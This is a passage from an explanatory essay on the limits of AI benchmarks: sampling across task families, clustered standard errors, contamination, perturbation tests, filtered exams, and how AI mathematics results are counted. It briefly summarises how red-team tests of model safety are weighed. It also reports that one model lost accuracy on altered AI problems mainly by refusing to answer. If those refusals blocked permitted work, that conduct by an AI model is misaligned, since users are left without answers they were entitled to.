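The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.051, or about 20 to 1 in favour of breadth. If the testers had drawn from only 14 families, including all 12 strong ones, the clustered model's chance of passing all five would rise to 0.40, and the ratio would fall to about 2.5 to 1. If they had drawn from the 12 strong families alone, the clustered model would be as certain to pass as the broad one, and the five successes would be no evidence of breadth.

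| Families the testers drew from | Chance that the clustered model passes all five | Likelihood ratio for breadth | Probability of breadth, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.051 | 19.6 to 1 | 95 percent |
| 14, including the 12 strong ones | 0.396 | 2.5 to 1 | 72 percent |
| Only the 12 strong ones | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |

The published result is five passes out of five in every row, so a reader who doesn't know how the testers chose the families can't tell which row applies. Even a little doubt about this greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the testers drew at random from all 20 families and a 10 percent chance that they drew only from the 12 strong ones. The clustered model then passes all five with probability 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.146, and the ratio drops from 20 to about 7. Testing more families would help only to a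 limited extent. If we were sure the families were chosen at random, seven passes would give a ratio of about 98 to 1. With the 10 percent doubt, no number of passes up to 12 could bring the ratio above 10 to 1.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If an attack works on 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failure favours safety by 9 to 1. If it works on 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, five failures in a row favour safety by only about 7.6 to 1. One test that clearly distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can therefore provide more evidence than several that barely do. Kaur also points out that rescoring or averaging the results later cannot add evidence that the tests did not collect.

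The assumption that a model always fails in a weak family is too strict. If it passed a fifth of the tests there by luck or partial skill, the ratio for five randomly chosen families would be about 8 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The ratio also depends on which hypotheses are compared. A model strong in 18 of the 20 families would pass all five random tests with probability 0.55, so five passes are less than twice as likely from a model strong in all 20. Five passes are therefore good evidence that the model has no large weak area, but a small one could easily go undetected.

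A failure is also easy to misread. Under the simple assumptions, one failed test proves only that the model isn't strong in all 20 families. A model strong in 18 would still fail at least one of five random tests about 45 percent of the time, so a single failure is compatible with great breadth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that enthusiasts cannot infer a broadly human range of abilities from an IQ test, and that sceptics cannot disprove general intelligence with one bizarre error. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without casting doubt on human intelligence.

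Real benchmarks leave out a large part of the domain. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* matched tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, to the activities that make up people's jobs. The benchmark with the widest coverage, GDPval, included 47.8 percent of work activities, and all the benchmarks together included 56.5 percent, which would be about 11 of the 20 families in the example. The benchmarks covered more of the broad types of skill, 85.4 percent of the study's 41 categories, so whether the untested activities are a serious gap depends partly on whether skills carry over from one activity to another. Low coverage alone also doesn't show that models are weak at the untested activities. That would be true only if the tested activities were the ones models are good at. There are reasons to expect some overlap, for example because tasks with checkable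 answers are easier to use for both training and testing.

### Why many questions from few families add little

Benchmarks often contain thousands of questions, but questions from the same family resemble one another. If a model gets one percentage problem right, it will probably get the next one right too, so we learn less from the second answer than we would from its answer to a question from a different family.

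Survey researchers have the same difficulty when they interview many people in each of a few places. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models a correction that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. Statisticians call the sets of related observations clusters, but "groups" avoids confusion with competence clusters. Let *N* be the total number of questions, *m* the number in each group, and *r* the correlation within groups, which is the share of the total variance in scores that lies between groups. If the groups don't differ at all, *r* is 0. If they differ and every question in a group gets the same score, *r* is 1. The questions are then worth as much as this number of independent ones:

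*n<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)*

If a sample has 1,000 questions, 500 from each of two task families, and *r* = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.3 = 150.7, so the questions are equivalent to about 6.6 independent observations. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's score and the true average. For a score of 90 percent, it is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of independent observations. That is about 1 percentage point for 1,000 independent questions, but nearly 12 points for 6.6.

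Adding questions from the same two families hardly changes this. Even a million of them would be worth only 6.7 independent observations, because with two families the effective number can never exceed 2 ÷ 0.3. Spreading the same 1,000 questions over more families helps a great deal:

| Task families | Questions from each | Effective observations | Standard error of a 90 percent score |
|---|---|---|---|
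| 2 | 500 | 6.6 | 11.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 64 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 270 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

Saban's results also suggest that a small sample works better when it is spread across the groups of tasks. When Saban used the groups to choose 50 tasks, the rank agreement was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 tasks chosen at random. A rank agreement of 1 means an identical order.

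A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, at least for groups smaller than a task family. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers were therefore equivalent to 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how grouping affects the standard errors of Anthropic models' benchmark scores. On DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.54 and makes DROP's 9,622 questions equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. Accounting for the grouping nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which puts each school maths problem into several languages, and raised it by about a tenth on RACE-H, another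 reading test. These increases imply correlations of roughly 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H.

The correlation could be higher still when the clusters are whole task families. If a model gets 95 percent of questions right in 12 of 20 families and 20 percent in the other eight, *r* is about 0.59, and 1,000 questions from two randomly chosen families would be worth about three independent observations. The more a model's accuracy varies across families, the less a large number of questions makes up for testing few families.

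Asking the same questions again helps even less. Miller divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from chance variation in a model's answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only the second. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. Asking each six times reduces it by five ninths, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

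With only two families, even the corrected standard error is a rough guide, because in practice researchers estimate the correlation from the scores themselves, and two families are far too few for that. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrected errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than about 50 groups. When researchers compare panels of 11 to 20 models and treat each model as one group, tests that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time do so 8 to 12 percent of the time.

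The formula corrects for groups of similar questions but not for a biased choice of groups. The uneven model just described averages 65 percent over all 20 families. If a tester takes 1,000 questions from only its 12 strong families, the model will score about 95 percent. Since it does equally well in each of these families, the estimated correlation will be close to zero and the standard error will be about 0.7 points, with or without the correction. Yet the score is 30 points too high as an estimate for the whole domain. Nothing in the data would reveal the error, because the sample has no questions from the other eight families.

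### Gans's model of uneven coverage

The 12-of-20 example has a sharp boundary between strong and weak families. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) instead lets a model's reliability rise and fall gradually across tasks. People often call AI "jagged" when its abilities vary greatly from task to task.

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along the line as a random path, so answers to neighbouring tasks are usually similar and answers to distant ones may be very different. The AI knows the exact answer only at certain knowledge points, scattered at random with an average of *λ* points per unit of length. For any task between two knowledge points it interpolates, which means that it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off an estimate. In a gap of length *X*, at distance *d*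 from one end, the expected squared error is

*σ² = d(X − d)/X*

The error is zero at the knowledge points and reaches its maximum, *X*/4, halfway between them. Its average over the gap is *X*/6, so quadrupling the length of the gap quadruples the average error.

Long gaps affect users more than their number suggests. Imagine a bridge with unevenly spaced supports, where half of the gaps between supports are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres. But someone at a random point on the bridge is in an 8-metre gap with probability 0.8, because those gaps take up 80 percent of the length. The gap that a person experiences therefore averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. This is the inspection paradox. In general,

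*experienced gap = average gap × (1 + CV²)*

where *CV*, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. On this bridge it is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. When knowledge points lie at random, *CV* is 1 and the experienced gap is twice the average.

Suppose a benchmark gives every gap the same weight, regardless of length. It will report an average error of 1/(6*λ*), but users whose tasks fall evenly along the line will see twice that, 1/(3*λ*). The benchmark understates their average error even if it measures the error in every gap perfectly, so a larger benchmark with the same weighting would not help.

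Gans treats a bigger or better-trained AI as one with more knowledge points per unit of length. Doubling the density halves the average error. But if the new points are scattered as randomly as the old ones, *CV* remains 1 and users still experience twice the error that the benchmark measures. In the bridge example, halving every gap gives gaps of 1 and 4 metres. The average gap falls to 2.5 metres and the experienced gap to 3.4, still 1.36 times the average. Gans uses this constant ratio to explain why surprising failures may not decline as fast as benchmark scores improve.

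Only the relative unevenness stays constant, though, and people often care about an absolute standard. Suppose an expected squared error of up to 1 is acceptable. With gaps of 2 and 8 metres, the error exceeds 1 in the middle 5.7 metres of every long gap, which is about 57 percent of all tasks. After all the gaps have halved, the error never exceeds 1, so the AI is good enough at every task even though it is as uneven as before in relative terms. If the points are scattered randomly, a few very long gaps always remain, but the share of tasks whose error exceeds any fixed limit shrinks as the density of points grows.

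In this model, a benchmark can also misdirect effort. On a 10-metre stretch with one gap of each length, users experience an average error of 1.13. Adding a knowledge point in the middle of the long gap lowers this to 0.60, while adding one in the middle of the short gap lowers it only to 1.10. On a benchmark that weights all gaps equally, the average error falls from 0.83 to 0.56 in both cases, so developers who relied on it would have no reason to prefer the repair that helps users more.

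### Testing the assumptions

In the model, relative unevenness stays constant only because Gans scatters the additional knowledge points at random. In practice, developers choose much of their training material. If they concentrate on weak areas, the gaps become more equal and the inspection paradox weakens, disappearing when the spacing is perfectly even. If they add mainly to areas that are already strong, relative unevenness grows. Gans allows for such choices in a separate part of the analysis, where developers can invest in more even coverage.

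Interpolation is a questionable description of what a language model learns. In Gans's model, the error depends only on how far a task is from known answers. But a system that has learned the rule for addition can apply it to sums quite unlike any it has seen, and a line of isolated known answers can't represent this. The more a language model relies on general rules, the less its weak areas will look like gaps between examples. It might instead fail wherever a task needs a rule it hasn't learned, even if the task seems close to familiar ones.

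Placing tasks on a single line is a smaller problem. With many dimensions, sparse regions would replace gaps, and a random task would still be more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one. However, the factor for the error may no longer be exactly 1 + *CV*². Even in one dimension, the factor of two comes from an assumption about spacing, not from measurements of any AI system.

The least realistic assumption is that users' tasks fall evenly along the line. People ask and write more about common matters than obscure ones, so training data is probably dense where demand is high. If so, fewer tasks would fall in the long gaps than an even spread would put there, and a benchmark that gave each gap equal weight could make the AI look worse than it is in use.

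### When a benchmark overstates value in use

A later version of the paper states the condition in terms of an organisation's own mix of tasks. According to Gans, the loss from errors in use exceeds the loss on the benchmark exactly when the tasks that the organisation uses most are those that the system handles worst. Let *u<sub>i</sub>* be the share of an organisation's work in category *i*, *b<sub>i</sub>* the weight of that category in the benchmark, and *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* the system's error rate there. Then

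*loss in use − loss on the benchmark = Σ(u<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>)ℓ<sub>i</sub>*

The difference is positive if the categories that the organisation uses more than the benchmark does tend to have the higher error rates.

Suppose a system makes errors on 2 percent of summaries, 10 percent of translations and 30 percent of scheduling tasks, and a benchmark weights the three equally. Its error rate on the benchmark is 14 percent. A publisher whose work is 60 percent summaries, 30 percent translations and 10 percent scheduling will see errors in about 7 percent of its tasks, half the benchmark rate. A travel agency with 10 percent summaries, 30 percent translations and 60 percent scheduling will see errors in about 21 percent, one and a half times the benchmark rate.

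Gans recommends that providers report results by task category, so that organisations can apply their own weights. With the three error rates above, the publisher and the agency could each calculate their own figure. But this works only for categories that somebody has tested. If a model succeeds on 95 percent of tasks in the categories that make up 60 percent of a company's work, and nobody has tested the other 40 percent, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 57 to 97 percent. To narrow that range, the company needs either tests of the missing categories or evidence that success in the tested ones predicts success in the rest.

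## Why benchmark tasks often fall where models are strong

The features that make a task easy to test also tend to make it easy to train on. A question with a known answer can go into a textbook or a training set as well as an exam, and developers can use a program that grades answers to train a model as well as to test it. Benchmarks therefore tend to sample tasks that a model is good at, even when nobody intends to make it look good. If testers instead chose task categories at random, the untested categories would be no harder for the model, on average, than the tested ones.

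### Overlap with the training text

Published text covers some tasks far more thoroughly than others. It includes thousands of worked solutions to school algebra, but little about how to tell from a colleague's tone that a project is in trouble. Benchmark writers need questions with reliable answers, so they turn to the same well-documented subjects. Even if none of their questions appeared in the training text, the benchmark will sample the subjects that the text covers best. It measures real skill in those subjects, but the score is a poor guide to skill in subjects that people seldom write about.

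Contamination is a more direct overlap, in which the training data contain test items or close copies of them. If a web page prints a test question with its answer, the model can learn to produce that answer without being able to solve similar questions. Bean and colleagues, in *Measuring what Matters*, expect this to happen even when developers act in good faith, and warn that remembering even part of an answer can distort the result. In their example, GSM8K, models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, so contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores.

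Memorised answers inflate a model's score more when the model would have done poorly without them. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of a benchmark's answers and solves the remaining questions at its true rate. It will score 96 percent on an easy benchmark where its true rate is 95 percent, and 28 percent, nearly triple its true rate, on a hard one where that rate is 10 percent.

### Training aimed at known benchmarks

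Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at. They can commission practice questions in the same style and train a model on them without copying any test items. They can also fit a model to a benchmark unintentionally. A team that tries twenty training methods and keeps the one with the best GSM8K score has chosen a method partly for its effect on GSM8K. Bean and colleagues regard this gradual selection of methods as effectively a form of contamination.

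Such training is hard to prove from outside, but comparing public and private tests can give a hint. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous record on the public puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, but it improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes two of the private puzzles. In one, built around common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In the other, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, considers this pattern consistent with training on similar puzzles, though Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 instead credit better reasoning. Both explanations may be partly right, since training on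 similar puzzles could improve a model's reasoning and also teach it tricks that work only on those puzzles.

### Answers that a program can check

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks whether each final answer is correct, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Because nobody has to grade the attempts, developers can repeat this at a very large scale. The method suits mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, computer code that must pass a set of tests, and proofs written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. It works much less well for tasks such as advising a grieving friend, where developers depend on the opinions of human raters or other models, which cost more or are less reliable than an automatic check.

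Benchmark makers prefer checkable answers for the same reason. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 percent of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer, and 40.7 percent used no other method. The preference extends to unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, which means the answers could not have leaked. But Epoch included only problems for which a program can verify a proposed solution, so even this benchmark samples the part of mathematics that best suits reinforcement learning.

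In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded by predicting that the methods would generalise to anything one can definitely test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). If Yudkowsky is right, checkable tasks form one very large competence cluster that contains most benchmarks.

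The evidence on tasks outside that cluster is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 generally matches or beats the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. However, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Opus 5.5 keeps the lead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two benchmarks of office work in which a judge assesses the finished work. But Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. Practice on checkable problems may also teach a model habits that help on other tasks, such as planning and looking for its own mistakes, but scores on checkable problems alone can't show how much those habits help.

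### Exams written for people

Human exams make attractive benchmarks because they come with official answers and a record of how people scored. They also come with decades of past papers and revision guides, many of which are in models' training text.

Examiners leave out skills that every candidate has, such as reading the clock on the wall or remembering an instruction from a minute ago, but a model may be weak at these skills. Examiners also adapt questions to human limits. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which gave language models trouble at the time. A model that can run code can easily get around this weakness.

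Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark makers usually choose tasks, starting with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out those that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each benchmark. Two experts independently reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

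Authors wrote new tasks by hand for 43.3 percent of the benchmarks, reused material from existing benchmarks for 42.6 percent, drew on human exams and other existing sources for 38.2 percent and generated tasks with language models for 31.2 percent. The figures overlap because most benchmarks had more than one source. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers also recorded how authors selected items:

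| Method of selection | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define the range of tasks, then pick items across it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep the items that satisfy stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take data that are readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define the range of tasks, then draw at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3 percent for convenience is the sum of the 12.3 percent of benchmarks that used only that method and the 27.0 percent that combined it with others. Elsewhere, the paper gives 27.0 percent as the total. Either way, more benchmarks relied on convenience than on random selection, which is the only method in the table that supports the usual statistical inference from sample to domain. The review does not show that the convenient tasks were easy for models. Whether they were depends on the causes already described,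 such as the abundance of published answers. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses many of the benchmarks that companies create themselves.

Some benchmark makers openly choose areas where models are strong. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, with 206 tasks in eleven domains such as chip design, finance and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they deliberately left out government and real estate because they want to track models where the models will matter most. This is sensible for comparing expensive models, but the resulting average does not represent the whole economy, and a reader who sees only the name GDPx might think it does.

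### Experiments that alter familiar tasks

If a model succeeds on a task only because the task is familiar, its score should drop when researchers make the task less familiar without changing the skill it requires. Researchers have tested this in several ways. The best-known results are from 2023 and 2024 and cover models far weaker than today's.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven ordinary tasks, each paired with versions that changed a standard assumption. In one pair, the model adds two numbers in base 10 and then in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. The digits 47 and 25 make 72 in base 10 but 73 in base 9, and the method of carrying is the same. In another pair, the model judges whether the opening moves of a chess game are legal, with the pieces in their usual places and with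 the knights and bishops swapped.

The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not the researchers told them to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues added easy questions to check that the models understood the changed rule. GPT-4 usually passed this check but still did worse on the altered task. In most cases, the models did better than chance, which suggests they had some ability that was not tied to the familiar version. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the finding as showing that the models have partial abstract skill but also rely on narrow procedures that do not transfer easily.

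GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, uses smaller changes. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used a program to produce 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Harder sets added one or two steps of reasoning, and another set added an irrelevant remark, as in the kiwi problem that Mitchell describes. New names and numbers only slightly lowered the stronger models' scores. The irrelevant remark lowered the weakest models' scores by as much as 65 percentage points, and lowered the score of o1-preview, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, by about 17. Later accounts sometimes fail to separate these effects. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, attributes drops of more than 60 percent to changed values as well as added clauses.

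*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina et al., 2024) gave many versions of a family riddle to models with high scores on standard benchmarks. In one version, Alice has four brothers and two sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4o was right about two thirds of the time, and most other models did far worse. Success rates varied widely when only the numbers changed. Since the reasoning was the same each time, a single correct answer was weak evidence that a model could solve the riddle in general.

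Tests from 2025 and 2026 show much smaller losses for the best models, though not for all. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still found that every model it tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 alterations to much harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. The open models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell to zero on some alterations, though all the models did fairly well when only the wording changed. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, but mostly because it refused to answer, which is not evidence that it cannot reason about the problems.

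*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, with changes ranging from slight to severe. Only GPT-4o mini, a small and by then dated model, collapsed when given distracting material. The stronger models also coped with most changes of format and wording. Some weaknesses remain on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models lost accuracy on altered olympiad-style problems, but it presents these cases as examples, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

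Letting a model write and run code does not necessarily help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested one model on GSM-Symbolic and found that a code-based method was the least robust to new names and numbers. Running a program does not correct mistakes the model made when translating the problem into code.

### How much the altered tasks prove

People also do worse on altered tasks. Most adults would be slow and make mistakes when adding in base 9, even though they understand addition. A drop in a model's score therefore doesn't prove that it lacks the underlying skill. It matters more whether the solver can work out the answer from the stated rule. An adult with paper and enough time usually can, and current models also produce long stretches of reasoning before they answer. A fair comparison would give people and models the same altered tasks and the same chance to work them out. This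 objection applies less to the riddle about Alice, because an attentive adult would find nothing unfamiliar in it.

Some alterations also make a task harder. A solver that gets each step right with probability 0.97 will solve about 89 percent of four-step problems, 86 percent of five-step problems and 83 percent of six-step problems. Even a solver that understands every step should therefore score lower on the versions of GSM-Symbolic with extra steps. Substituting new names and numbers of similar size is a cleaner test because it leaves the number of steps unchanged, and strong models' scores fell only slightly on that test even in 2024.

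The improvement since then is evidence against the early failures being permanent limits of language models. It is weaker evidence that models are now robust in general, because nearly all the recent tests use mathematics, where models train on many problems whose answers can be checked. Developers have also known about GSM-Symbolic since 2024 and could have trained on their own variations. Even if they did, a model that can solve any number of fresh variations has the skill those problems require. It is less clear whether models can handle altered tasks in fields where developers have no ready supply of variations.

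### Selection against the models

Benchmark makers can also choose tasks at which models are weak. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring close to the maximum on older tests. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, and their questions had to have precise, unambiguous answers. The organisers rejected questions that the leading models could answer, so contributors had a financial reason to look for the models' weaknesses.

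Such a filter can greatly lower the first scores. For example, a model might always answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, get another 200 right half the time and never get the last 200 right, for an average of 70 percent. If the organisers let it try every question once and drop those it answers correctly, they remove the 600 and about 100 of the uncertain ones. The model will get about 50 of the remaining 300 right at the next attempt, a score of 17 percent.

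The filter also exaggerates later progress. Suppose a new model can answer all the uncertain questions and half of those that the old model never got right. It would average 90 percent on the original 1,000 questions, 20 points more than the old model, but 67 percent on the 300 questions that passed the filter, 50 points more. The actual filter used several models, so the size of its effect on any one of them will differ, but the direction is the same. The best score of early 2025, 8 percent, therefore understated what models knew about academic subjects, and the climb to Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2 percent probably overstates how much they have improved across those subjects.

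The improvement is nonetheless large. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance*, reported an intermediate score of 53 percent for Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which can include web search and a program for running code, so part of the difference may come from those. Leaked answers may also have contributed, especially as memorised items make the most difference on hard tests. Scale AI kept back a private set of questions for this reason. A much higher score on the public set than on the private one would suggest overfitting.

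Memorisation is unlikely to account for most of the rise, because AI has meanwhile solved research problems whose answers nobody knew. It is harder to tell whether the rise reflects wider ability or growth in one cluster. The gain spans dozens of subjects in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities, but every question has a short answer that a program can mark. Scale AI cautioned that a high score alone would not suggest autonomous research ability or artificial general intelligence. Models have since shown autonomous research ability in mathematics through their proofs rather than their exam scores.

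Other tests of Fable 5.2 suggest that its abilities have grown at very different rates. In the results that Mowshowitz collects, it beat Opus 5.5 on scientific work at a computer terminal (74.6 percent to 58.7) but trailed it on the programming test ProgramBench (85.6 percent to 91.2). On the Legal Agent Benchmark, the best Claude score rose only from 6.4 to 7.2 percent. A score that low may partly reflect strict marking, since a long task offers many chances for a disqualifying mistake. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its combined index of benchmarks. The rise on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore evidence of much greater ability on difficult academic questions, but claims about legal work or an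 analyst's job need tests of that work.

### Counting the failures in mathematics

Calculating a success rate requires counting failures as well as successes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, discussed on 1 August 2026 ten mathematical results from OpenAI that each cost less than $2,000 in computing. He remarked that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

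OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October 2026 included that number. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company ran an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems (9.3 percent). It soon withdrew three of the manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives OpenAI's own breakdown, in which 63 percent of the 372 were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 5.9 percent of those it attempted.

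The 372 results are impressive even when counted against all 4,000 problems. They include 90 of the problems on one list of the 500 most important in mathematics, and each took, on average, about as much computing as running a publicly available model for three hours. But the record on all 4,000 suggests that, given similar effort, the model would make progress on roughly one in eleven similar problems and completely solve one in seventeen. Someone who saw only the 372 results might expect it to solve almost any open problem. Even the rates from the full record depend on which problems are listed and how much effort goes into them. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45 percent, and Mowshowitz thinks the company was trying far less hard in October than it could have.

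An overall rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If the 4,000 problems were spread evenly over 20 fields, the model might have succeeded on 18 or 19 in every field, or on 93 in each of four fields and none in the others. The published results span most broad areas of mathematics, which rules out anything like the second pattern, but the successes could still be concentrated on one kind of problem that occurs in every field. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model could not solve.

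A count of successes can also mislead. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers run their AI agents on a pool of 57,410 open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Tom's Guide, in *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a single weekend*, found that many of the solved problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences. In other cases, an agent had given a valid proof of a wrongly stated problem. Dividing 2,616 by 57,410 doesn't give a success rate either, because agents may not have attempted every problem in the pool.

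A list of problems fixed before the results come in avoids much of this trouble. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes individual AI discoveries as existence proofs, which establish that a model can do such work at least once, and offers its fixed set of problems as a way to learn more. The Riemann hypothesis had a similar advantage. Mowshowitz argues that until it was solved, one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it, but people had named this one as the challenge to watch for decades beforehand.

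Many people suspected that AI was especially good at one part of mathematics, finding counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture, and a computer can search through candidates much faster than a person. In July 2026 Alpöge used a Claude model to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when certain functions can be reversed. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, called the result "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do". If AI succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples, its record would be a poor guide to how well it could solve problems that need a general proof.

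In OpenAI's October release, 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, or 21 percent. Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 conjectures are false, so that figure means little without a comparison. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* compares AI's results with those of human mathematicians. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, so AI's successes did not determine the list. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. People therefore produced one counterexample for every three other results. If AI had been three times as successful with counterexamples, relative to general proofs, as people were, counterexamples would have made up half its results instead of a fifth.

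The comparison is imperfect because the problems still open in 2026 may include a different proportion of false conjectures than the problems people settled earlier. It also tests only one suspected cluster, in a subject where every proof can in principle be checked. To look for other clusters, mathematicians would need OpenAI's list of the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no reported progress, sorted by field and by the kind of argument that eventually settles them.

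## Whether benchmark scores correlate across language models

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. If this pattern is strong enough, it matters less that benchmark makers pick convenient tasks, because skill at those tasks would still be a guide to skill elsewhere. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have looked for this pattern, called a positive manifold, among models and found mostly positive correlations. Most of them estimate that one dimension captures between 50 and 90 percent of the variation.

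### Models in place of people

Spearman correlated schoolboys' marks in different subjects. Researchers do the same for AI by treating each model as a pupil and each benchmark as a subject. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then correlate the columns. For example, if four models score 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent on a mathematics benchmark and, in the same order, 40, 45, 65 and 70 percent on a legal one, the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.96.

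Researchers can then extract a general factor as they do for people. Many use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible. This sum is the first component, and each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible. The first component usually accounts for a larger share of the variance than a general factor would in the same data, because it includes some variation specific to individual tests as well as what the tests share.

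Language models are harder to divide into separate individuals than people are. Many models are slightly altered copies of others, and developers build each new model to outdo the last, so a set of models is not like a random sample of people.

### Studies before 2025

The earliest studies used models far weaker than today's and are now mainly of historical interest. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from the HELM collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors gave the best balance between fit and simplicity: comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of text). Together they accounted for 82 percent of the variance, with comprehension, the largest, accounting for 33 percent.

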